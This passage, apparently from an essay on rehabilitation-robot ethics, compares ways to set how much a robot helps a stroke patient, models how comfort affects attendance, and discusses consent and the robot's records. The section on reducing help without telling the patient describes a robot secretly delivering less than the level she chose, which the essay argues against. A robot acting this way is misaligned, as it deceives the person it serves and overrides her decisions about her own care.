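The robot can measure its own share and could learn the 0.8 from her choices about comfort, but it cannot measure w, which is a judgement about how much comfort is worth giving up for recovery. An engineer who sets w to 0.6 in the software has settled the dispute between patient and therapist without knowing either of them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept single scores like this in narrow settings where people are willing to trade one value against another. A patient may be willing to make that trade for ten reaches but not for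 a year.

Two other designs avoid a universal w. A minimum-effort rule could require the patient to do at least half the work and otherwise follow her choice. Or the therapist could set a range, say from 0.4 to 0.7, and let the patient choose within it. The table compares what two patients with the same comfort curve would get, one who cares only about comfort and asks for 0.8 and another who has a w of 1 and asks for 0.3.

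| Design | Robot's share for the patient who asks for 0.8 | Robot's share for the patient who asks for 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting with w = 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Minimum-effort rule | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Free choice within the therapist's range | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The weighting gives both patients the same help, even though one of them wants to work harder. The minimum-effort rule restricts only the patient who wants to do less. But the required minimum, half of the work, may be more than a weak patient can manage. Setting the minimum at half of her capability would avoid this, but the robot would have to estimate that capability.

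The range gives the first patient an easier session than the minimum-effort rule, and it keeps the second from working as hard as she would like. The lower limit may be there to protect her from strain or repeated failure. The range's main advantage is that patients can see both limits, so they can ask why the robot stops at 0.7 and argue for 0.8. For therapy, a range that patient and therapist agree on seems the best of these designs. The man who has chosen comfort needs no upper limit at home, because he is no longer asking anyone to help him recover.

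### Patients who stop coming

A patient who hates the sessions may stop attending them, so comfort can also aid recovery. The formula leaves this out and counts comfort only as a tradeoff against recovery. In the next illustrative table, total effort is the patient's share of the work multiplied by the number of sessions she attends.

| Robot's share | Sessions attended | Total effort |
|---|---|---|
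| 0.8 | 20 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 3.2 |

The strictest setting produces the least total effort, even less than the most comfortable one. A therapist who ignored the patient's preference in order to protect her recovery would therefore have undermined that recovery.

If attendance follows a straight line through these three points, total effort peaks when the robot does about 53% of the work, which corresponds to a w of about 0.55 in the comfort formula. Even a designer who cared only about total effort would therefore give comfort considerable weight. This holds only if effort counts equally whenever it occurs and attendance depends this strongly on comfort.

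Attendance may also depend on who chose the setting. *Supporting stroke survivors to meet their personal rehabilitation needs* reports that survivors who felt in control of their plans because they shared in the decisions were more committed to rehabilitation, including practice on their own. This doesn't prove that control produces commitment, because people who are committed from the start may take a larger part in decisions. If control does produce commitment, a patient who chose a setting of 0.5 herself would attend more sessions than one whose therapist imposed it.

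### Reducing help without telling the patient

A robot could also avoid the argument by giving the patient less help than she thinks she is getting. There is some justification for not telling her, since patients would not want to hear about every small adjustment, and a warning would spoil a test of whether she lifts harder when support drops.

If a robot reduces its help without telling the patient, she may take a failed reach as a sign that her arm is getting worse. If it increases its help without telling her, she may mistake the robot's work for recovery. Either mistake could affect what she decides about her therapy. It is worse still if she sets the assistance dial to 0.7 and the robot delivers 0.5, because it has overruled her while she thinks it is following her choice. If the robot will not deliver the level she sets, it should tell her.

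A patient can agree in advance to unannounced changes in how much the robot helps. Before the first session, the therapist could explain that the robot will withdraw help when it can, sometimes without warning, and that the patient can see at any moment how much it is helping. Her consent would cover the purpose of the training, the range of help, who may change that range, and what happens when she asks for more help. They should also agree on when to review these terms.

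Consent also has to cover the robot's records. A therapist could learn from a home robot's log that a patient let the robot do nearly everything. Sorell and Draper hold that care robots should not normally report on their users to outsiders without permission. Draper, Sorell and colleagues later gave focus groups a related case, in which a character called Marie autonomously resists enablement, and asked them to consider disclosure to a healthcare professional involved in her care.

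Consent means less if a person would lose a lot by refusing. Sorell and Draper see no objection to taking back a state-funded rehabilitation device that its user leaves idle, but removing a robot with several functions because one goes unused would take away the others too. If refusing resistance training meant losing her exoskeleton, the older woman might agree to exercises she didn't want just to keep its help on her walks. Her consent would be free only if she could turn down the training and keep the assistance.
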